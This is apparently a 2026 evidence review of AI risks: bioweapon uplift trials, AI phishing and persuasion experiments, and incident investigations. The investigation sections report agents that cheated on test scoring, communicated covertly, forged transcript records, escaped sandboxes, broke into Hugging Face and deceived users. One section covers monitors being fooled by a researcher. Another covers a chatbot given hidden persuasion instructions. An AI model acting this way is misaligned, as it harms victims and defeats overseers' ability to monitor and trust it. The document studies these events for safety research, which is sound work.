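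In June 2026, Anthropic reported a trial of Claude Mythos 5 in which five teams devised scenarios for a biological catastrophe. Each team had a biologist with a PhD, an operations expert and an experienced AI user. The teams reported moderate to high uplift for most stages, with the least help in obtaining materials and producing the weapon. Every plan had critical gaps. The teams judged their own uplift, which is weaker evidence than a comparison with a group without AI.

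To test whether its model Beam would add to an existing danger, the AI company Reflection compared novices using Beam with novices using the open-weight model Kimi K3. The novices wrote plans for producing one dangerous virus, and a specialist scored each plan against 14 requirements. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the results were not statistically significant and that nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The company is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

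Kimi K3 is a sensible comparison for deciding whether one more release adds risk. But if every developer compares its model only with the latest rival, each increase may look small while the total risk keeps growing. Comparing models with the internet alone would show the total increase.

Tests of models without human users suggest that practical judgement is still a weakness. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratory records and asked AI agents which experiment to run next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed. Choosing the right hint would take expertise that a novice lacks but an expert might have.

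Results also depend on the kind of evidence in the test. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a set of 100 routine tasks in November 2026. It points out that many older tests use images selected for scientific papers. Everyday laboratory work produces unclear images, failed experiments and contradictory results.

### Help for people who are already skilled

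Skilled people may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask better questions and spot wrong answers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, also suggests that experts could use AI to work in neighbouring fields where they lack training. This possibility is harder to study, and there is less evidence for it.

Anthropic ran an exercise on a defensive problem, protecting a crop from an imagined disease. Six biologists, three of whom specialised in plant disease, each worked with an AI expert and Claude Mythos 5 for 16 hours. Two of the three teams without a specialist beat every specialist team on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

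This suggests that the model made up for missing specialist knowledge, but there were only six teams. If specialist knowledge made no difference, non-specialist teams would still take the top two places by chance one time in five. There was also no group working without AI, so the time saved could only be estimated.

AI has also helped with real laboratory work. OpenAI's *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 devised changes that made one routine procedure 79 times as efficient. This shows that a model can contribute more than textbook knowledge, though it does not mean that a whole project would go 79 times faster.

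Specialised biological design models, unlike chatbots, learn mainly from biological data. Researchers use them to predict how a biological design will behave or to propose new designs. They can help develop medicines, but they could also help a capable group create something more harmful than what exists in nature. They currently seem more useful to skilled users than to novices, because the user has to choose a sensible goal, judge the output, and make and test the design. General-purpose agents could lower this barrier by running the tools for people who do not understand them. The novice trials by Active Site and by Scale AI and SecureBio were not designed to measure the effect of combining agents with these tools.

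Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of the company's higher threshold, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It thought the model could probably speed up a well-funded expert team's work on a new biological weapon and improve the team's chances of success. In September 2026, MCNAIR published an outside review of Anthropic's judgement on the later Mythos 5.1, which recommended larger human trials and independent risk assessments. These would be valuable because Anthropic designs most of the tests and also decides whether to release the model.

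### Safeguards without proof of danger

Bengio and colleagues report that some developers added safeguards in 2025 without waiting for proof that AI could help a novice make a weapon. Anthropic, for example, applied its stricter AI Safety Level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, partly because, in the company's own small trials, the model had noticeably improved novices' plans for acquiring a biological weapon.

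Active Site later included Opus 4 in its laboratory trial and found no significant uplift. This does not show that the precaution was a mistake, because the uncertainty interval still allowed for a more than twofold improvement and the company had to decide months before the results were available. METR estimates that the recent filters for dangerous weapons questions probably took teams of engineers months to develop, so a company that waited for a clear warning would have no such filters ready when it came.

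By 2026 Anthropic was treating Mythos 5 as if it had crossed the lower threshold, though it admitted it could not be sure. It released a version for general use, Claude Fable 5, with filters that block some advanced biology requests and can pass them to a less capable model. Vetted researchers can apply for access to the full abilities. The filters also catch some legitimate work, because Anthropic chose broad coverage over precision to release the model sooner. They would not stop a government that stole the model, and Anthropic thinks a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of doing so.

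Older safeguards seem to have been weak. In the computer-based trial by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past them. This figure is weak evidence about the stricter protections on Opus 4, because only 11% of participants used that model. The participants were also answering test questions, which may look less suspicious than a request for help with an attack.

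Better evidence will come slowly. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four leading models came out while it was running. METR therefore proposes large trials about twice a year, with quicker tests for each new model in between. If a trial reveals a problem, the developer of a closed model can tighten its safeguards. That is not possible with an open-weight model, so protection has to come from other measures, such as checking orders of synthetic DNA and detecting outbreaks early.

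## Experiments on deceiving and persuading people

Unlike the biology trials, in which AI helped the participants, experiments on fraud and persuasion make the participants the targets. Researchers randomly assign whether each person receives a message from, or talks with, an AI or a human. Many trials also have a control group, which gets ordinary spam or a chat about a neutral subject. The researchers count clicks on a link, measure trust with a questionnaire, record how much money people give away, or ask for an opinion before and after a conversation.

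Ethics boards would not let researchers take participants' savings, so fraud trials stop at a harmless substitute, such as clicking a link. Persuasion trials can measure changes of opinion directly, but they usually pay people to take part in the conversation.

### Clicks on phishing emails

A phishing email is made to look trustworthy so that the recipient will click a link or reveal information. Spear phishing tailors the email to one person. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues spent about 34 minutes per target researching and writing emails by hand. Their AI tool searched the web for each person, wrote a profile and composed an email for about four cents.

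They tested the tool on 101 volunteers, recruited mainly through universities, who had stated their field of work and expected to receive targeted marketing emails. The team told them the real purpose afterwards. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial that was part of a university's phishing-awareness training. The system in that trial started with only email addresses and used AI models on the researchers' own computers.

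| Type of email | Clicked, Heiding and colleagues (101 people) | Clicked, Czybik and colleagues (about 7,700 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12% | 3.9% |
| Targeted, written by people | 54% | 24.2% |
| Targeted, written by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Targeted, written by AI with human corrections | 56% | Not tested |

In both trials, people clicked on targeted AI emails far more often than on generic ones. The trials had different results on whether AI can match a skilled person. The 2024 trial had only about 25 people in each group, so the true click rate for its AI emails could be from about 35% to 71%. Its human experts also sent the same email to everyone in their group, designed to appeal to students and researchers in any field, whereas people in the larger trial wrote to recipients individually. Czybik and colleagues made little effort to optimise their system, and regard their 10.0%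 result as a low estimate of what an attacker could achieve.

Click rates also depend heavily on the subject of the email. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) describes an earlier experiment with 7,225 students in which the average click rate was 13.3%, but the rate for one theme was 37.3%. Comparing groups within the same trial is therefore much more informative than comparing rates from different trials.

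In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Each person received one to three emails, and 12 people (11%) clicked on at least one. The trial had no human-written emails for comparison, so we can't tell whether AI made the emails more effective. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful than usual.

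### The gap between a click and a loss

Someone who clicks may still close the page, get help from a bank or refuse to enter a password. One of the older volunteers who clicked, an 85-year-old retired doctor, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the payment.

Heiding and colleagues could find no credible estimate of how often a click leads to a loss, so they borrowed figures from legitimate online marketing, where the median share of visits that end in a sale is 2.35%. If fraud had the same rate, a 54% click rate would mean about 13 paying victims per 1,000 recipients. Their lowest and highest marketing figures would give about 3 and 43. This range is so wide that click rates are nearly useless for estimating fraud losses.

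The trials are better evidence about the cost of tailored emails than about how convincing they are. A criminal can use AI to send them to thousands of people for a few cents each, even if they are less convincing than the best human-written ones. In the larger trial, targeted emails written by humans got about two and a half times as many clicks as the AI ones. But an attacker who had to spend half an hour on each email would reach far fewer people.

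Ethical limits also affect who researchers can test and how. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked people to rate how suspicious emails seemed instead of sending the emails to their intended targets, because a direct test "raises substantial ethical concerns". But people asked to judge an email read it more carefully than people clearing an inbox.

### A week of conversation

Romance-baiting is a fraud in which a criminal befriends or courts the victim over weeks or months, then recommends a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed insiders and found that the work is mostly conversation. In one Myanmar operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff found victims and built trust before senior staff took over to get the money.

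The team tested whether AI could gain people's trust. It told volunteers they would text with two people for seven days, but one of the two was an AI agent. Volunteers had to spend at least 15 minutes a day texting with each. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless phone app.

Of the 22 people who finished, 46% installed the app at the AI's request and 18% at the human partner's. They reported significantly more trust in the AI and typically sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. Several described it as kind or a good listener.

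The human partners were university staff who had six hours of training and did this as part of their jobs. Real fraudsters have months of practice and often work under threat of violence, so the trial does not show that AI outperforms them. The two partners also recommended different apps, and some participants may have wanted one app more than the other. Another ten people left before the end, for reasons the team says were unrelated to the study.

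It is much clearer that the AI could keep up the pretence. Some participants had doubts, but nearly all of them decided that they were talking to a person. When the team revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly guessed which, so the chats had contained clues. The team kept the trial to a week partly to limit emotional attachment, and monitored the chats for signs of distress. Real frauds last longer and involve much larger requests than one about a free app, so the 46% cannot be used to estimate how many people would hand over their savings.

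### Telling cloned voices from real ones

AI can copy a person's voice from a recording, which lets a criminal pose as a relative or an employer. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024) tested clones of more than 200 speakers. According to *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), a review of voice evidence, listeners judged a clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. They recognised recordings as AI-generated only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

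*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) used an online game to test synthetic speech more broadly, including voices that did not imitate anyone in particular. The 1,768 players heard one clip at a time and decided whether it was real or fake. They spotted 71.2% of the fakes, almost the same as the 72.9% in a similar game in 2021. But they correctly judged only 64.1% of the real recordings to be real, down from 72.7%. Fakes from commercial services were the hardest to spot, and players identified 61.3% of them.

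Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of real speech but no worse at hearing signs of a fake. The first claim is well supported, but the second is doubtful. Listeners called more real recordings fake without catching more fakes, so they were worse at telling the two apart. If they had only become more suspicious, they would also have caught more fakes. Newer fakes probably sound more natural, and listeners' greater suspicion made up for this.

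The players chose to take part and knew that any clip might be fake, but someone who answers a call from an apparently distressed relative has no such warning. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) points out that most listening tests use short clips without context, whereas a fraudster supplies a story and a reason to hurry. Too much suspicion can also do harm, since a person who distrusts every call may ignore a real emergency.

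### AI against debaters and fundraisers

Unlike a fraudster, a persuader may be honest, and the listener may be right to change their mind. Persuasion matters for resilience because whoever controls a persuasive AI system could use it to influence many people at once.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text, typically for 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

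| Persuader | Extra movement towards the persuader's side, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament for the public | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | About 13 |

The 56 debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and studied what it would have said in their own earlier conversations. This narrowed the gap but did not close it.

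The AI's main advantage seems to have been the amount of information it could supply. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the team limited the AI to human length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. These limits also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart. The advantage may be smaller in speech, where long replies take time to deliver. It may also be smaller against campaigners who can paste in prepared text, which the experiment did not allow.

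In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. On average, those who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to professional canvassers gave 6.6 pence more. The AI's effect was about three times as large, though the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is much easier than donating from a household budget.

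Most of the effect on opinions wore off. When the team contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. The team could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot slips political arguments into everyday use. They built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters in three US states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of these voters to three groups.

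For the next eight weeks, one group used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The instructions said to do so briefly, and only when the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used the normal chatbot. At the end, each person in one of these groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

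The covert arguments moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, with an uncertainty interval from −1.6 to 3.7. The open conversation moved it by 21 points. The team measured the 21-point change immediately after the chat and cancelled a follow-up planned for four weeks later, so nobody knows how much of it lasted.

The covert effect was small partly because basic income rarely came up. The team had chosen the subject because it is relevant to everyday talk about jobs and money, and paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen any mention of it. The team then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's chatbot, but 40% of the covert group still never saw a mention of basic income.

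Rarity only partly explains this, because even among people who received an argument because of the hidden instructions, the estimated effect was only about a fifth of that of the open conversation. The covert passages were short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the open chat. This fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that persuasion depends on the amount of information.

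Covert persuasion worked better when people were already discussing the subject. Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media, and it covertly favoured one side with some of them. This changed opinions about half as much as the open conversation on basic income did, and some of the effect remained three weeks later. A hidden slant could therefore matter more on subjects that users raise themselves and discuss at length.

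### How the two persuasion results fit together

Hackenburg and colleagues measured how far a persuasive conversation moves a person's opinion. Velez and colleagues measured this too, along with how often an ordinary user would encounter the argument. The two studies found very similar effects for open conversations. The 21-point figure from Velez and colleagues counts people only as for or against a payment. On the original five-point scale, the average answer moved by 0.49, or about 12% of the scale's range, while Hackenburg and colleagues found a movement of about 13 points on a 100-point scale. The covert arguments moved people by only about 1% of the scale.

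A company that wanted a larger effect could make its chatbot raise politics more often or argue harder, but users would be more likely to notice. Even with the restrained version used in the experiment, users rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were a little less willing to keep using it. On the other hand, the experiment changed only the chatbot's instructions. A company could also train a model to be more persuasive, or slant its answers on many subjects for years, and an eight-week trial on one policy is weak evidence about the effects of either.

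### What this leaves open about elections

Neither study measured votes. In an election, persuaders must first get people's attention. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic in which about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting. If one voter in a hundred had a conversation that moved support by 21 points, and the effect lasted until polling day, overall support would change by about 0.2 points, which could decide only a very close contest.

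In both studies, participants heard a case for one side and answered questions before anyone could contradict it. In a campaign, opponents reply, and if they used the same models, the two efforts might largely cancel out. If only one side had access to the best model, it could gain an advantage. No trial has tested either situation with real voters during an election.

Opinions about candidates may also be harder to change. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because many Americans have no firm views on it. They invited 4.97 million voters, but fewer than one in a thousand enrolled, and those who took part were more politically engaged than average. Hackenburg and colleagues used paid online survey participants, who had agreed to read long replies from a stranger.

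Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that some campaigns already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. The campaign can raise the subject itself, but voters can still ignore the message. State influence operations face the same problem of finding an audience. To predict the effect on an election, researchers would need to know how many people reply, how long they stay in the conversation, and how much it changes their minds.

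## Investigations of AI agents that exceeded their instructions

Investigators of a real incident, unlike researchers running an experiment, have to work out what an AI agent did and why from the records it left behind. In 2026 they had several serious cases to study, most of them from AI developers' own training and testing.

### Means, motive and opportunity

The widest of these investigations, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), covered agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the reasoning the models write as they work, and told METR how they used and monitored AI internally.

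METR asked whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without any human's knowledge or permission. It split the question into means (which harmful actions the agents could carry out), motive (whether they might attempt them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards).

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) reports that agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but were much weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived users or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. METR knew of no agent that had taken an extreme step to gain long-term power, except in artificial scenarios.

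To test the safeguards, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort. But the monitors can read a model's reasoning, and they would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes. METR therefore thinks current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors.

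METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change within months.

Any company taking part in METR's report could have withdrawn without the public finding out, and could remove non-public information about itself. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not fully support and that mattered little to its conclusions. The report is therefore better evidence of the problems it describes than of the absence of worse ones.

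METR also keeps a public list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, of 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. Each case is scored for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception, and 25 involve both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user who looked closely. No agent on the list managed to disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught all 44. But an agent that did erase the evidence would probably not be on the list.

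### The Hugging Face intrusion

Two months after METR's report, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software and had reduced their safeguards, as is common in such tests. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and collaborate, and did not plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

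OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report trace the events back to May. An agent in training could not get a file it needed, so it left a note on an internal service that other agents used. Other agents found the note and began to leave their own, and the service became an improvised message board.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves the first note |
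| Late May | Agents reach the internet, and an OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
| June 27 | Staff trace a security alert to a test, but the on-call team advises that the test need not stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken control of the internal service. Rebuilding it wipes the message board |
| July 8 | A day after testing resumes, agents create a new board and regain internet access |
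| July 10 | An agent gets into Hugging Face users' accounts and shares the means with others |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's own systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| July 19 | Agents gain administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, and an alert starts an investigation |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and tells Hugging Face |
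| July 21 | OpenAI announces its role |

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents on the new board. These agents sent over 70,000 messages and files by July 13, and about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

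The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored. Many had tasks that nobody could solve by the permitted method. Within hours of setting up the board, they found a way to produce the right answers without solving the tasks, but they thought the scoring program would check their method and fail them. They hoped records of other test runs on Hugging Face would help them get past this check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the agents could have passed days earlier, and the break-in did not improve their scores.

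During the attack, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, copied four private code repositories, and obtained passwords and a limited amount of internal data. One agent altered a private repository, but the change never reached a released product. The agents also used accounts belonging to customers of other companies. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, a week before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. A victim may therefore have to contain an attack by AI agents before the company that runs them can help.

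### The causes that OpenAI identified

OpenAI named four patterns of misaligned behaviour that contributed to the break-in: reward hacking, persistence with tasks that looked impossible, unauthorised communication, and a tendency to adopt other agents' goals.

Complex forms of cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and the training then rewarded them. The agents had plenty of reason to cheat on the test, because OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication arose from training in which it had allowed agents to work together.

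The agents' written reasoning shows most clearly how they influenced one another. One agent noted that it should not harm real systems without authorisation, and paused. Another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission. A few agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data. Controlled studies have found that cheating spreads between agents, which makes OpenAI's explanation more credible. But OpenAI arrived at that explanation after the event and cannot say how much each pattern contributed.

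OpenAI also blames gaps in its safeguards. It was already monitoring the reasoning of many models in training, but not in these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, although OpenAI checked the monitors when it already knew what they should find. Staff would also have had to act on the alert, and they had seen warning signs in May and June without stopping the agents permanently.

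In a later experiment, OpenAI gave the model the same instructions and supporting software as its customers' version of ChatGPT, and the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the test fell more than 100-fold. This is good news for ordinary users, but developers will still want to test hacking ability with safeguards off, and those tests need much stronger containment.

### What the outside investigators could see

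Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

The investigators read the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, nearly all from July 7 to 13. At first OpenAI provided only about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, OpenAI gave them a much broader set, which they estimate captured a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They revised their report substantially after receiving it.

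Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for three people to read, so the investigators had agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One write-up did not make clear that an agent had been malicious and deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, so the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them, though they found no sign of this.

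The agents had also tampered with some of the evidence, leaving false records of what an agent had done in about 7% of the transcripts. The forgeries that the investigators found were all small, obvious trials, but more skilful ones would be harder to spot.

The investigators' agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, the full extent of the breach, the quality of the company's response, and everything after July 13, including the takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster. For information on these subjects, the public has to rely mostly on OpenAI and the advisers it hired. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, though the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions without a note saying so. They admit that some of their editing decisions reflected a worry that other companies might stop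 inviting outsiders in.

Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, called for "radical transparency" and asked OpenAI to release the details so others could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The security expert Marcus Hutchins was more suspicious of OpenAI's first announcement, calling it "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Hutchins has a point about the tone, since a company that sells AI may gain from seeming to have built something formidable. But the main facts have support beyond OpenAI's word, because Hugging Face detected the intrusion independently and Wijk and colleagues saw the agents' messages.

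### A badly set test or a step towards loss of control

On the milder reading of these events, the agents were trying too hard to pass a badly designed test. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist, then gave it tasks it could not solve and no good way to stop. The agents sought information about the scoring and falsified records to fool a scoring program. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Activity on the board fell sharply when many of the test runs ended on July 12.

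Others see the incident as a serious step towards loss of control. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot" and says that today's models make loss-of-control incidents possible. Agents that were supposed to be isolated pooled their work for days, and most of those on the board joined the attack although they recognised that it was outside their task. Some stopped working on their own tasks to gather passwords and access that might be useful to the group. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found material left over from the earlier activity and used it to regain administrator access.

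OpenAI had started all of these runs and could still end them, so this was not loss of control in the full sense. It stopped the tests soon after it began investigating the July 19 alert. By July 23 it reported that it had shut down all work with the research model's family, but on July 29 it found one more version running. This fits METR's conclusion that agents could start something unauthorised but not withstand a serious effort to stop them. However, such an effort can begin only once somebody understands what is happening, which took more than two months from the first note.

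These agents gathered passwords, computer access and allies in order to pass a test, much as Omohundro and Bostrom would have expected. Both readings are compatible with this behaviour, but they differ on what such agents would do next. If the milder reading is right, the agents should lose interest once they have passed, or once they are told that they may give up. Under the more worrying reading, at least some would keep their access, or resist people who tried to take it away.

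Researchers could test this by giving the same model tasks it can solve, or by rewarding it for reporting that a task is impossible. If the break-ins stopped, bad test design would explain most of what happened. Researchers could also let agents pass the test and see whether they kept trying to extend their access, or have staff begin shutting them down and see whether they tried to prevent it. The investigators' remit did not cover how the behaviour developed in training or whether the agents would have done something more harmful, though both would be useful to know. OpenAI has blocked access to the research model, even for its own researchers, so these experiments would need a change of policy or a similar model.

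Evidence from another laboratory suggests that impossible tasks are only part of the explanation. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a hacking test in July in which the UK institute deliberately gave agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. Some agents targeted real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to trick a volunteer into accepting malicious code for a public software project, but the volunteer refused. A mistake in the instructions had made some tasks look impossible by permitted means, but agents also overstepped in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

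AISI found no resulting harm. It is still unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people and when they thought it was all part of the test. The victims could suffer the same harm in either case, but an agent that thinks they are fictional has a different fault from one that knows they are real.

### The September internet-access case

On September 20, after OpenAI had tightened its controls, another research model got onto the internet. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the model was learning to search and was supposed to use only a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the restrictions and reached a public chatbot service.

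Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the system meant to stop the run automatically did not work, and the model kept going for about two and a half hours (Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026)). Detection was still much faster than in July, when OpenAI took days to link an attack on another company to its agents.

OpenAI had relied on a safety case, a structured argument that the system was safe to run. The safety case assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong. OpenAI stopped the affected run, and about five days after the breach it paused other training and testing of its most capable models and any use of those models with tools. It said that it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards,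 and that it expected to have to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

Hours before announcing the pause, OpenAI disclosed that it was also reviewing what its agents had done on US government websites that summer. According to Condon, agents found keys for accessing Department of Education data, and others reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission without being asked to. Neither case appears to have exposed non-public information. The research organisation Transluce reported that agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

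### Why these cases cannot show how often it happens

METR's list of 44 incidents cannot be used to calculate how often agents misbehave, because it leaves out the agents that behaved well. METR took 18 of the cases from its own tests, choosing those it thought most interesting from more than 100 successful cheats. Another 24 came from public documents, and two from companies that asked to remain anonymous.

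Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three from OpenAI. The counts depend on how hard each company looks and how much it publishes, so they do not show that Anthropic's models misbehave more often. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

A rising number of reports can mislead in the same way, because companies are looking harder for models that exceed their instructions. Models may well also be doing so more often as they become more capable. On September 16, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new process for staff to report them (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The incidents involved unreleased models that, among other things, hid errors and misused credentials (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal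 Reporting Framework*). In August, Meta had disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system during a test (*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks*, 2026).

The share of agents that misbehaved in the Hugging Face case depends on which agents we count. Of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined it. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If there were 20,000, about 6% used the board and 3.5% joined the attack. These figures don't predict what would happen elsewhere, because the agents influenced one another and nearly all ran on the same model, which makes the attack statistically closer to one event than to 700 independent ones.

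AISI's incident is more useful because the institute reviewed every run of its test. Agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs (about 8%). Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. None occurred in the 44 runs with the other five models. The runs were not fully independent, because some agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

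The 8% applies to one difficult hacking test with open internet access and some filters turned off, and AISI has seen no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. To measure the rate in ordinary use, a company could review a random sample of all its agents' sessions and publish how many crossed a limit it had defined beforehand.

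## Records of hostile actors using and attacking AI systems

When a criminal or a spy uses a commercial AI model, the company that runs it keeps a record of what the person asked for and what the model did. Most of what the public knows about such misuse comes from companies searching these records and choosing which cases to publish.

### How investigators learn about misuse

AI companies use automatic filters to find suspicious accounts, and investigators then work out who is behind them. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for breaking its rules on hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds had used AI to make attack tools such as malicious software, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). A company can sometimes catch an operation while its members are still preparing it, but it usually can't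 see what they do with the results.

Security firms start from the victim's computers, so they can see what an intruder broke into and took, but they often have to infer whether the intruder used AI. In May 2026, for example, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) concluded with high confidence that criminals had used AI to write an attack program. The program contained tutorial-style comments and an invented severity score, both typical of AI-written code.

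Governments can draw on secret intelligence and bring criminal charges. In 2023 the US Department of Justice accused Chinese officers of harassing dissidents abroad, and OpenAI later found similar tactics in the notes of a ChatGPT user. National cyber agencies also publish warnings, such as a report by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) of a marked rise in AI-driven attacks. This helps show the overall trend, but not what AI did in any one attack.

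### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the activity, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases.

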